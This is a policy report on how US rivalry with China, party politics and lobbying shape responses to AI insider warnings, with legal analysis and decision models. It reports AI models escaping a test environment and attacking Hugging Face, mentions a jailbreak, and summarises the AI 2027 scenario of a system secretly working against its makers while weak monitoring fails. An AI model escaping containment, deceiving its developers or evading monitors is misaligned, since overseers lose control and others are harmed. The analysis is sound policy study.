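# How rivalry with China and party politics shape the US government's response to warnings from AI company insiders

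## What counts as an insider warning, and what a government can do about one

An insider warning is a statement to officials or the public, by a current or former employee or executive of a frontier AI company, that the company's systems or practices are dangerous. Frontier companies build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the most capable level at the time. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the leading ones are American, so their insiders address a government that sees AI as a race with China, is divided by party, hears constantly from lobbyists, and since January 2025 has had a president who wants faster development. One claim is that such a government will respond to a warning by tightening security much more readily than by halting training. Testing that claim requires defining a warning and establishing what officials could lawfully do about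 one.

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation on X and wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a slower pace. On 14 September President Donald Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax on Truth Social. He attacked Amodei by name and, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), said that the United States must not lose an AI race with China. Coxon had warned that people may fail to control AI, and apart from denying this, Trump responded by talking about competition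 with China.

### Warnings and whistleblowing

The definition covers both Coxon and Amodei. It excludes Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, who demanded urgent action the same week but speaks from outside the industry. One drawback of the definition is that it groups a researcher who quit with a chief executive who stayed, though listeners have different reasons to doubt them. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said Amodei's call smacked of "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from newer rivals (The Straits Times, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). That objection hardly applies to Coxon, who had just given up his job. His critics instead described his exit as part of a coordinated plot promoted by effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good, partly by preventing AI disasters.

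Insider warnings also include more than whistleblowing. Coxon rejects the word whistleblower because, in his view, he gave away no company secrets and only said in public what researchers discuss in private, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. American law mostly protects private-sector workers who report particular kinds of illegal conduct. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that many of the most serious AI risks are not illegal yet. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made this complaint in an open letter in June 2024. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company.

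Legislators have since proposed or passed thresholds that fit AI better, though they differ a lot. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, would protect AI workers who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. California's SB 53 protects safety disclosures only where the risk exceeds 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A statement as general as Coxon's is still an insider warning, but it would probably not count as "specific" under Grassley's bill, even if it is true.

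### Theft, misuse and loss of control

Insiders warn about at least three dangers, and the remedies are different enough that lumping them together spoils the analysis.

Theft means that a foreign state copies a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces and that anyone with suitable hardware can run. The remedy is better protection of the laboratories. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, argue that Washington must treat that protection as a national security responsibility and not as each company's business decision. Halting training would do little to prevent theft, since the thief takes weights that already exist. A theft warning also blames a foreign rival, so an official who sees AI development as a race has every reason to believe it.

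Misuse means that a person directs a model to do harm, such as breaking into a company's network. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release a model called Mythos to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos carried out, with some reliability, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person 20 hours. A government can address misuse through tests before release, limits on who gets access, or a ban on release, all without stopping training.

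Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) separates it from misuse and ordinary system failure because those have an owner whom the government can order to act. By September 2026, the usual example was the July attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share code, by OpenAI models that had broken out of their test environment. OpenAI was still evaluating those models, so a ban on release would not have prevented the attack. Tighter containment inside the company would help, as would a decision not to build the next system until containment works. A training halt is therefore at least an obvious remedy for loss of control, though not for theft or misuse.

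Real warnings mix these together. AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's essay about a swarm of AI agents that in 6 to 12 months might be able to take over the entire internet. That could be read as a warning about loss of control or about cybersecurity, so an official can respond to whichever part suits them. A government that responds to a warning about uncontrollable agents by guarding model weights against Chinese spies has done something useful, but it has not addressed the warning.

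### Six responses

The possible responses can be roughly ranked by how much they interfere with AI development. This ranking doesn't reflect how wise each response is.

1. Dismissal, where officials deny or ignore the danger. Trump's posts of 14 September are the plain example. No legal authority is necessary.
2. Inquiry, where officials ask for facts. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on AI testing and cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Congressional committees can hold hearings. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection regulator, can demand confidential business information for an industry study without alleging any wrongdoing.
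3. A disclosure duty, where developers must report to the government or the public. President Joe Biden's executive order of 2023 required developers to report on training, protection of weights and safety tests. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute for directing industry, and Trump revoked the order when he returned to office. Congress and state legislatures can write such duties into law.
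4. A security measure, meaning a step that guards models or limits misuse and accidents while training continues. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 created a voluntary review of frontier models before release and a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*. A president can offer a voluntary scheme by order; a compulsory one probably needs Congress or a state. Mandatory incident reporting belongs partly here and partly with disclosure duties.
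5. A release restriction, which stops or limits the use or sale of a trained model without stopping training. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so, as Maldonado (2026), in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, explains, it had to take both offline for everyone.
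6. A training halt, meaning a binding stop, for a time or until conditions are met, on training models above some level. The example is a legislative proposal. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, want to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator sets safety rules, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a 'Hoax'*.

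States can act on several of these rungs unless Congress preempts them by overriding their laws with a federal one. A president generally cannot do that alone, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. Courts act only when someone brings a case, which can be against a company or against the government. Colgan and colleagues conclude that if a private operator refuses to shut down a runaway system, the realistic route is a court order. Companies can sue to block regulation, and *Governing AI R&D* (2025) groups the likely challenges under the First Amendment's protection of speech, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment. In the 1990s, courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption software as unconstitutional restraints on speech.

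### Could Washington stop a training run?

No federal statute plainly authorises it. Trump wrote in September that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. That is true in some areas, but existing statutes cover training poorly. The most thorough survey is the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, written while Biden's order was in force. It concludes, in short, that the executive branch could not track and license frontier models without new legislation.

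The closest fit is Title I of the Defense Production Act, under which the president can make companies put defence contracts first and, on paper, can allocate materials and facilities. The Institute describes two ways to turn this into a partial licensing system. The government could allocate scarce chips only to developers that meet its conditions, or it could order developers that fail the conditions to put other work ahead of dangerous models. Either would come close to a halt for the companies affected. The Institute calls this use unprecedentedly aggressive and thinks it unlikely. No president has used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, and during the Covid pandemic the government used the act to speed up production of masks and ventilators, never to hold production back. The act also lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication,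 gave the latest extension as running through September 2026.

Export controls are quicker. Commerce can send a company a letter requiring a licence for a particular export, with immediate effect and without the public comment that a new rule requires, as it did with the chipmaker Nvidia in August 2022. The June order against Anthropic came with a 90-minute deadline, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein concluded that the government has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent legal framework for when to use it, as summarised in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). But the order was based on foreign access, which includes access inside the United States, because showing a controlled item to a foreigner there counts as an export. A similar order for a model still in training would shut out the developer's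 foreign staff, which might slow the work badly, but its American staff could carry on.

The remaining statutes fit worse. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers transactions that involve a foreign country or national, in an emergency that arises at least largely abroad. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close certain radio-emitting devices in an emergency. A lawyer could stretch "device" to cover a data centre, though no president has tried. The FTC could treat reckless development as an unfair practice, but only one company at a time. Ball and Frazier doubt that any of the emergency or defence statutes would let the president even compel tests before release. If they are right, the statutes are even less likely to let him compel a halt. Trump's June order claims no such power. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center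 for Business and Human Rights, 2026) stresses that, under section 3(c), nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing for developing or releasing models.

Finding the target would be the easier part. Colgan and colleagues note that training a model takes far more computing power than running one, so the sites that can do it are fewer, larger and more visible.

The government has one way to support a voluntary slowdown. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the president can approve agreements among companies, which gives them a defence against antitrust suits. The Institute's examples of what an agreement might cover include a pause, or an agreed pace for larger training runs. This would not be a training halt in the strict sense, because it would depend on the companies' consent. Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk all backed a slower pace in September, but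 the approval that would protect a joint pause from antitrust suits has to come from the president, who had just rejected the idea.

### Four filters, and how to tell them from a weak warning

A filter is anything other than the evidence in a warning that changes how likely officials are to believe it or which response they choose. One filter is race framing, which presents AI policy as a contest with a rival, usually China, in which slowing down means losing. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, used it when he said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". An official who accepts this framing can still believe the danger is real, but acting on it then seems to risk losing the race.

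Party politics works through cues, signals of the party a claim or speaker belongs to, which listeners use as a shortcut for judging the claim. Trump gave one when he grouped AI fears with the Russia investigation and his impeachments as the work of "Radical Left" Democrats, in posts that NDTV Profit's *Trump's AI Message* reproduces. Not all Republicans followed it. John Thune, the party's Senate leader, was working with Democrats on a catastrophic-risk bill at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026).

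In lobbying, companies, investors and their allies use money or access to press officials. In one case described in Lawfare, phone calls from Sacks and other technology leaders reportedly derailed the signing ceremony for the June order, and the version Trump signed twelve days later cut the government's 90-day window for early access to models.

Accelerationist policy is government policy that removes constraints on AI development to speed it up. It overlaps with race framing but doesn't depend on it. For example, Trump's plea not to "kill the Golden Goose" is an argument about American growth that would hold even if China had no AI industry.

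Officials may also discount a warning because it is weak. Coxon published no documents, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admired his courage but questioned his forecasts. Huang has a financial interest because Nvidia sells AI chips, but a careful official with nothing at stake could also read Coxon's posts and decide not to act.

Evidence that a filter is at work would ideally come from cases where the warning stays the same and the audience or the label changes. If people respond differently to the same text once it carries a party's name or a sentence about China, the evidence in the text cannot explain the difference. Survey experiments can test this cleanly, though usually with voters and not with the officials who decide. Comparisons between administrations, or between governments, involve real decisions, but much else differs between the cases. The opposite test keeps the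 officials the same and strengthens the evidence. OpenAI's admission that its own models had attacked Hugging Face was far harder to dismiss than a resignation post. If officials who had dismissed weaker warnings changed course after admissions like that one, it would be much more plausible that they had dismissed the earlier warnings because the evidence was weak.

The Commerce order suggests that proof alone doesn't decide whether the government acts, because this administration moved quickly on disputed evidence. Officials acted within days on a report of a single jailbreak, a prompting technique that gets around a model's safeguards. Anthropic objected that the technique was narrow and also worked on other deployed models. The kind of danger may explain the speed, since this was misuse that could clearly lead to a cyberattack. Or the reason may be the company involved, since Anthropic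 was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon over military use of its models.

Since January 2025 the filters have mostly pushed in the same direction, so a single refusal cannot show which of them mattered. Even if the president had believed every word of Coxon's posts, no statute plainly let him stop a training run, so the absence of a halt is weak evidence of a filter. It would be more useful to know whether anyone with the power to ask Congress for that authority did so.

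## What theory predicts when a warning meets a race

A president's decision to ask Congress for the power to halt training depends partly on whether the benefits of a halt seem to outweigh its drawbacks. Fear of a rival can make those drawbacks seem much larger, and simple arithmetic shows by how much.

### A threshold model

The model here is only an illustration. It comes from no published source, and its numbers are placeholders.

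An official hears an insider warning and thinks it has probability p of being true. If it is true and nobody acts, the damage is D. A security measure costs c_s and removes a share s of the damage. A training halt costs c_h, in delayed products and idle data centres, plus R, the loss the official fears if a rival pulls ahead in the meantime. It removes a larger share of the damage, h. The expected costs are:

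- doing nothing: pD
- a security measure: c_s + p(1 − s)D
- a halt: c_h + R + p(1 − h)D

Security beats inaction when p is greater than c_s/(sD). A halt beats security when p is greater than (c_h + R − c_s)/((h − s)D).

Suppose the damage is 100. A security measure costs 2 and prevents 40% of it, while a halt costs 10 and prevents 90%. With no rival, the official should adopt the security measure once p passes 0.05 and move to a halt once p passes 0.16. If the official fears a loss R of 30 from falling behind, the security threshold stays at 0.05, because R doesn't appear in it, but the halt threshold rises to 0.76. An official who gives the warning a 50% chance of being right would halt training if there were no rival, but adopt only the security measure if R were 30. Once R reaches 42, a halt never beats security, even for an official who is certain that the warning is true.

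If officials fear the rival enough, warnings could lead to security measures more readily than to a halt, even without prejudice or lobbying. But the result depends on the kind of danger and on what the rival does.

| Situation | Security beats doing nothing when p is above | A halt is the best option when p is above |
|---|---|---|
| No feared loss to a rival | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Feared loss of 30 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
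| Feared loss of 30; security prevents only 5% of the damage | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Feared loss of 30; security prevents nothing | never | 0.44 |
| Feared loss of 30; a halt prevents only 60%, because the rival keeps building equally dangerous systems | 0.05 | never |

For loss of control, s may be close to zero, because protection against theft doesn't address it. The middle option is then best for almost no values of p. An official who understood this would do nothing until p reached about 0.44, and would then want a halt. A government that answers a loss-of-control warning with security measures either believes that containment works, which would mean s is not near zero, or is responding to some other danger in the warning.

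If the rival stops too, R falls to zero and the halt threshold drops back to 0.16. An agreement also keeps h high, because nobody else is building the dangerous system. If one country halts alone, its rival can keep building, which can raise the threshold and lower h.

Party distrust lowers p, the probability an official gives to a warning. Suppose an official would give a warning a probability of 0.2 if it came from a trusted colleague, but halves that because the speaker looks like a political opponent. At 0.1, the official still favours security measures but no longer favours a halt, even with no rival. Distrust would have to cut the probability by 75% before the official stopped favouring security measures too. If the official fears a loss of 30 from China, they wouldn't favour a halt even at 0.2, so a strong enough fear of China can hide the effect of distrust and the other filters.

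The model is crude because it assumes that one official decides, knows the losses involved and can order a halt, a power no American official clearly has. It also assumes that security measures would not set the US back in the race, which a committed accelerationist would dispute. If the official feared a loss of just 3 from mandatory testing, the security threshold would rise from 0.05 to 0.125.

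### Where the fear of losing comes from

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde offered an influential account of how such fears gain political force in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Their theory, securitization, holds that issues become security matters through what people say about them. A speaker with some standing declares that a threat endangers the survival of a nation or something else people value. If the relevant audience accepts this, the speaker can justify measures that ordinary politics would not allow, whether or not the threat is real.

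In securitization theory, Coxon and Trump were making competing claims about survival, Coxon on behalf of humanity and Trump on behalf of America. The theory suggests that the claim with the more powerful speaker and the more familiar enemy has the advantage, and that the resulting measures will target that enemy. Export controls and secrecy fit that prediction better than a halt does.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) shows that by 2025 the China claim was common among both companies and politicians. Republican senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. Some insiders combined the China claim with a warning. In 2023 Amodei told the Senate that AI could pose grave threats to national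 security within two to three years, and also that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. A senator who believed all of that testimony had good reason to want security measures and to oppose a halt.

The main objection to securitization theory is that it explains past events better than it predicts future ones. The theory doesn't specify which audience matters (voters, Congress or one president) or what will make that audience accept a claim. A claim that survival is at stake can also lead to restraint, as it sometimes did with nuclear weapons.

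*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives more exact predictions. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus precautions wins. Its AI succeeds with a probability equal to its level of precautions, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

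When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that slightly cuts its precautions becomes more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. These effects balance when each team's precautions equal µ/(en), where e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. If that figure is above 1, teams take full precautions. With µ and e both at 1, two teams each take half the possible precautions and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If there are only two teams and the enmity between them is halved, the chance falls from 50% to zero.

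Every team in the model already knows how dangerous its shortcuts are and takes them anyway. If real governments behave this way, warnings that convince them the danger is real won't be enough. Somebody also has to reduce the enmity or the number of racers. Some warnings might even backfire. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns its own capability. An insider who reveals how close a company is to a breakthrough gives competitors this sort of information.

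Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications, including that all teams are equally hostile to each other and that they go straight to the equilibrium. The bigger gap for this report is that the model has no government that could punish a team for cutting corners. It also assumes that every precaution slows a team down, which is one of the points Abiri disputes in the case for racing.

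### Does racing protect the racer?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, attacks the belief behind R, which is that an extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight. He calls this belief the Regulation Sacrifice and argues that it makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow companies down substantially, and winning the race makes a country safer on balance.

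On the first point, he cites Stanford's AI Index, which reports that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on a popular chatbot ranking shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure and, in 2024, $109 billion of private AI investment against China's $9.3 billion. Cheaper training, openly released models and researchers who change employers all spread knowledge quickly. The evidence is good for that period, but the ranking measures what chatbot users like, which may be a poor guide to military usefulness, and the gap could widen again.

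Abiri's evidence that good rules don't slow innovation comes mostly from other industries. American drug reviews, for example, fell from a median of 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. He concedes that some rules are costly and gives the Dodd-Frank banking law as an example. To show that China also regulates AI, he notes that a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's chatbot by roughly six months. That example weakens his case, since six months is a long time in a close race. His examples are about tests, standards and approval procedures. They suggest that c_s is low, perhaps even negative, but they don't show that a training halt would cause little delay, since a halt is meant to stop work.

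Abiri's third point is that a country that races without safeguards may be building weapons for its rivals, who can steal a finished model or modify a published one. Deregulation also removes the rules on testing and access that would limit AI-assisted disinformation and biological weapons. Each country's deregulation makes the others feel less safe, so they deregulate too. International relations scholars call this a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself lead others to respond until all are worse off. Abiri thinks the argument for deregulation survives partly because companies benefit from it and partly because people tend to see competition as more zero-sum than it is.

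The best case for racing begins with the possibility that AI will speed up AI research. Abiri credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the argument that a lead could then compound, while safety discoveries spread freely and also help those behind. If so, a lead of a few months could become permanent, and R could become nearly as large as D. Proponents add that the winner may fix the values of the most powerful systems, so a democracy should win. They also say that safety researchers need frontier models to study. The case is stronger still because a halt in one country leaves the danger in place elsewhere, as the last row of the table shows.

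Abiri replies that being first doesn't help if the weights leak, and that researchers with full access to frontier models still struggle to fix known failures. Against the argument that a lead compounds, he cites chemical weapons and biotechnology, where he says early rules gave lasting advantages to the countries that followed them. This is his weakest reply, because neither technology could improve itself. His point about leaks is stronger, but supporters of racing can accept it and guard the weights better. The two sides could therefore agree on protecting the laboratories and still disagree about a halt. They disagree about whether a short lead can become a lasting one, and the rapid narrowing of the gap between chatbots in 2024 doesn't settle that.

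### Whether officials believe the speaker

The other half of the threshold model is p, and here the research is mostly about ordinary people and much less about officials.

Experiments suggest that party cues can strongly influence people's views on policy. In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen gave students welfare proposals along with each party's position. Liberals supported a harsh plan, and conservatives a generous one, when they believed their own party supported it, and they denied that the party's position had influenced them. If people respond to AI warnings the same way, Republicans will assign a lower p to an identical warning once the president has blamed such fears on Democrats. Polling on AI, covered later, can test this directly.

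Motivated reasoning means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome, so people look for flaws in arguments they dislike and readily accept ones they like. It predicts that stronger evidence may not bring the parties together. Someone who merely distrusts Coxon should take notice when OpenAI admits that its own models attacked another company, but a motivated reasoner can read that admission as proof that the companies need better cybersecurity, or that they want attention.

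The main objection to party-cue theory is that people often follow a party because they know nothing else about the subject. John Bullock found in *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011) that when people had some information about a policy, it affected their views at least as much as cues from party leaders. Officials get briefings that voters don't, so cues may persuade them less, but they need those voters at the next election and may follow a cue they privately disbelieve. The problem with motivated reasoning as an explanation is that two people who start with different views of a company's honesty can draw different conclusions from the same admission without either being biased.

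Regulatory capture theory holds that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, as the economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). A few companies with a lot at stake organise more easily than millions of people who each have a little at stake. For AI, the theory gives predictions that seem to conflict. Companies will resist a halt and prefer voluntary schemes, and Abiri notes that in 2025 OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership with the government while Google asked Washington to override state laws on frontier models. But an established company may also welcome rules, which made Sacks's accusation against Amodei plausible enough to repeat.

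This flexibility is the theory's weakness, because if both regulation and its absence count as capture, no outcome can count against the theory. Congress also deregulated US airlines in 1978 although most of them objected, which a simple version of the theory doesn't predict. Showing capture in AI requires evidence that a company's pressure changed a policy, such as drafts from before and after a phone call, and not just that the policy suits the company.

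Warnings should be more believable when the speaker gives something up to make them. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that when speakers sacrifice nothing by speaking, they can convey less the more their interests differ from the listener's. By that logic, an adviser who usually benefits from one answer is most informative when he gives the other. A researcher who gives up a salary to say that his employer is dangerous should therefore persuade more than a chief executive who gives the same warning and keeps his job, and a company that admits to an accident should persuade more than either.

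Suppose an official starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the danger is real, and that a resignation like Coxon's is four times as likely if it is real as if it isn't. The resignation raises the official's estimate to about 17%, just past the threshold for a halt when there is no rival. With a feared loss of 30, the resignation would have to be about sixty times as likely if the danger is real for the official to prefer a halt. No single resignation is that informative, because these companies have thousands of employees and a few would probably quit in alarm even if the danger were small. Making a sacrifice shows that the speaker is sincere, but a sincere speaker can still be wrong. The sacrifice also has to be visible. Critics who described Coxon's exit as a coordinated plot were in effect saying that he had lost less than it seemed.

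### *AI 2027* and the leaked memo

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) imagines how such a warning might be received. Kokotajlo is the former OpenAI researcher who risked his equity to stay free to criticise the company. The scenario drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, but it is fiction, and is evidence only of what some well-informed people found plausible.

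An American company called OpenBrain is racing a Chinese one called DeepCent. Early in 2027 the US president considers nationalising OpenBrain but instead adds security requirements to its defence contract. After China steals a model, military and intelligence staff join the company's security team. Later, new clearance rules push out some employees who sympathise with AI safety, for fear they might become whistleblowers. In September researchers find signs that the newest system, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. They ask the company to stop using it, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is two months behind.

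In October someone leaks their memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, and foreign governments, including China's, demand a pause. The White House instead expands its contract to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4, while the chief executive proposes extra safety training and monitoring, which would let work continue at almost full speed.

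The threshold model fits the early part of the scenario well. A theft leads to new security measures, and nobody in charge thinks a halt is worth losing the lead. R is enormous because the scenario assumes that AI speeds up OpenBrain's research to a year's progress every week, so a pause of a few weeks would give up a few years of progress.

The scenario differs from the model in several ways. The model starts when an official hears the warning, but in the scenario the warning first has to get past the company, which has already removed some of the people most likely to give it. The government also acts on fears about lost jobs and OpenBrain's growing power, as well as about Agent-4, and a committee gives it more control over the company whichever fear turns out to be justified. The model has a single damage term, D, and assigns no value to control. The largest difference is China's position.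 In the model, a rival willing to stop cuts the threshold for a halt from 0.76 to 0.16. In the scenario, China is losing and so has already sought an arms control treaty, but the Americans never seriously explore one because they prefer to extend their lead and doubt that a treaty could be enforced.

The compromise also looks odd if Agent-4 really is working against its makers. Extra monitoring by weaker systems might then achieve very little, so s would be near zero and the middle option should be unattractive. It appeals to the committee because nobody can prove how little it achieves. The scenario then splits into two endings. In the Slowdown ending, according to the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. That later scenario, by the same nonprofit, gives OpenBrain two strong competitors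 only a month behind. If they are American, a binding federal halt could cover all three companies, whereas a voluntary stop by OpenBrain would give them the lead.

Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*. By then the group behind it was proposing to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring laboratories to be more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. In the race model, spreading power could increase the risk, because extra teams usually make a disaster more likely. It could still work if enmity between teams also fell. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, five teams with an enmity of 0.2 are exactly as safe as two teams with an enmity of 0.5.

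## How Washington received insider warnings before and after January 2025

Ten months before *AI 2027* came out, while Joe Biden was still president, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind issued a warning titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Insiders gave two more prominent warnings that year. The official response to all three is the baseline for judging what changed when Trump returned to office in January 2025.

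### Three warnings in 2024

The signatories feared dangers as grave as loss of control and human extinction, but they addressed all four of their demands to the companies and none to the government. They wanted employers to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism, to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, to allow open criticism that protects trade secrets, and not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information after other routes have failed. They argued that only insiders knew enough to hold the companies to account, and that contracts kept insiders quiet. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

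OpenAI had already backed down over its non-disparagement agreements in May after press coverage, and it told reporters that it agreed with part of what the letter called for, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI colleagues warn race for AI could lead to 'human extinction'*. In July, five senators, four Democrats and an independent, wrote to Sam Altman to ask about the company's safety commitments and its treatment of staff who raise concerns. Their inquiry led to no legal duty, and more than two years later Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to pass the first federal whistleblower law written for AI workers.

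Leopold Aschenbrenner's warning should have been the easiest for Washington to accept, because it concerned Chinese espionage and called only for better security. But it first had to get past his employer, OpenAI, where he worked on the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. In June 2024 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo the year before, calling the company's protection against foreign theft of model weights and research secrets "egregiously insufficient". He shared it with a few colleagues and managers, who mostly found it helpful. A few weeks later, after a major security incident at OpenAI, he sent the memo to a couple of board members.

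By his account, the board then pressed management about security, and human resources gave him a formal warning and told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party. OpenAI later fired him for leaking because he had shared a planning document with three outside researchers, which he says was normal practice. He also says the company told him it would have given him only a warning if it had not already warned him over the memo.

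This is Aschenbrenner's side of an employment dispute, and he admits that he was probably annoying at times. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment for Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, and it later told the New York Times that his security concerns had not led to his dismissal. He turned down nearly $1 million in equity that came with conditions so that he could speak freely. In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum that made foreign spying on American AI companies an intelligence priority. This fit what Aschenbrenner wanted, but he probably had little influence on it, because the security agencies had worried about technology theft for decades.

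Insiders took the third warning directly to Congress. On 17 September 2024, four people who had left AI companies or their boards testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley was its senior Republican. It was the subcommittee's sixth AI hearing of that Congress, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, from Blumenthal's office.

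One witness, William Saunders, had resigned from OpenAI that February and had signed the June letter. He testified that, for long periods, he or hundreds of other employees could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4 (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2024). His sworn testimony supports part of Aschenbrenner's account, which was not given under oath. Saunders also thought it plausible that within three years someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI had dissolved the superalignment team after its leaders resigned.

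The witnesses made more requests of government than the letter contained. Saunders wanted independent testing before and after release, and an official contact point for whistleblowers. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, proposed disclosure rules, research into measuring AI systems, outside audits, whistleblower protection, more technical staff in government and clearer liability. David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta, supported licensing and warned against voluntary schemes. He said industry lobbyists in California regularly got legislators to change "shall" to "may". Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, asked for research funding and compulsory documentation. None of the four called for a halt to training in their opening statements, but Toner said employees at several companies had told her they wanted outside rules to help them slow down.

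Hawley, the Republican, raised China to challenge the race argument. He observed that earlier witnesses had often said Congress should do little or nothing or else lose to China, and asked Toner why she disagreed. She called the argument an "all-purpose excuse to not regulate". She said China was regulating its own AI industry fairly heavily and was struggling with a weak economy and American controls on chips, while light rules in the United States might make consumers trust the technology more. Senators at the hearing did not divide neatly by party over the race argument, whatever role party plays in it today.

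Senators spent much of the hearing on subjects other than AGI. Amy Klobuchar asked about paying journalists and banning election deepfakes, Marsha Blackburn about privacy and musicians' likenesses, and Blumenthal about sexual images of children. These are real harms, but the senators already had bills or settled views on most of them. John Kennedy, a Republican who questioned Harris closely about what a licence would achieve, said that the public did not understand the witnesses and that often he didn't either. Legislators steered the discussion towards subjects they already knew, so the warning about AGI was partly lost before party politics or rivalry with China played a role.

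Blumenthal promised that the text of his and Hawley's framework would appear very shortly. The framework would have licensed high-risk developers and created an independent regulator, but that Congress ended without passing it. Twelve days after the hearing, California's Democratic governor vetoed the most ambitious state safety bill.

The strongest federal measure of the period was the reporting requirement in Biden's executive order of October 2023. It came before all three warnings, but after a public statement of May 2023 in which Altman, Dario Amodei and other executives compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular reports in September 2024 but did not finalise it. Testing by the government's AI Safety Institute depended on voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

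### The new policy in its own words

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, as item (ggg) in a list of repeals, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. Three days later he signed its replacement. The administration then explained its policy in a speech, a press statement, a plan and another order, and the emphasis varied more than the word "accelerationist" suggests.

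| Text | Danger | China and speed | Security tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
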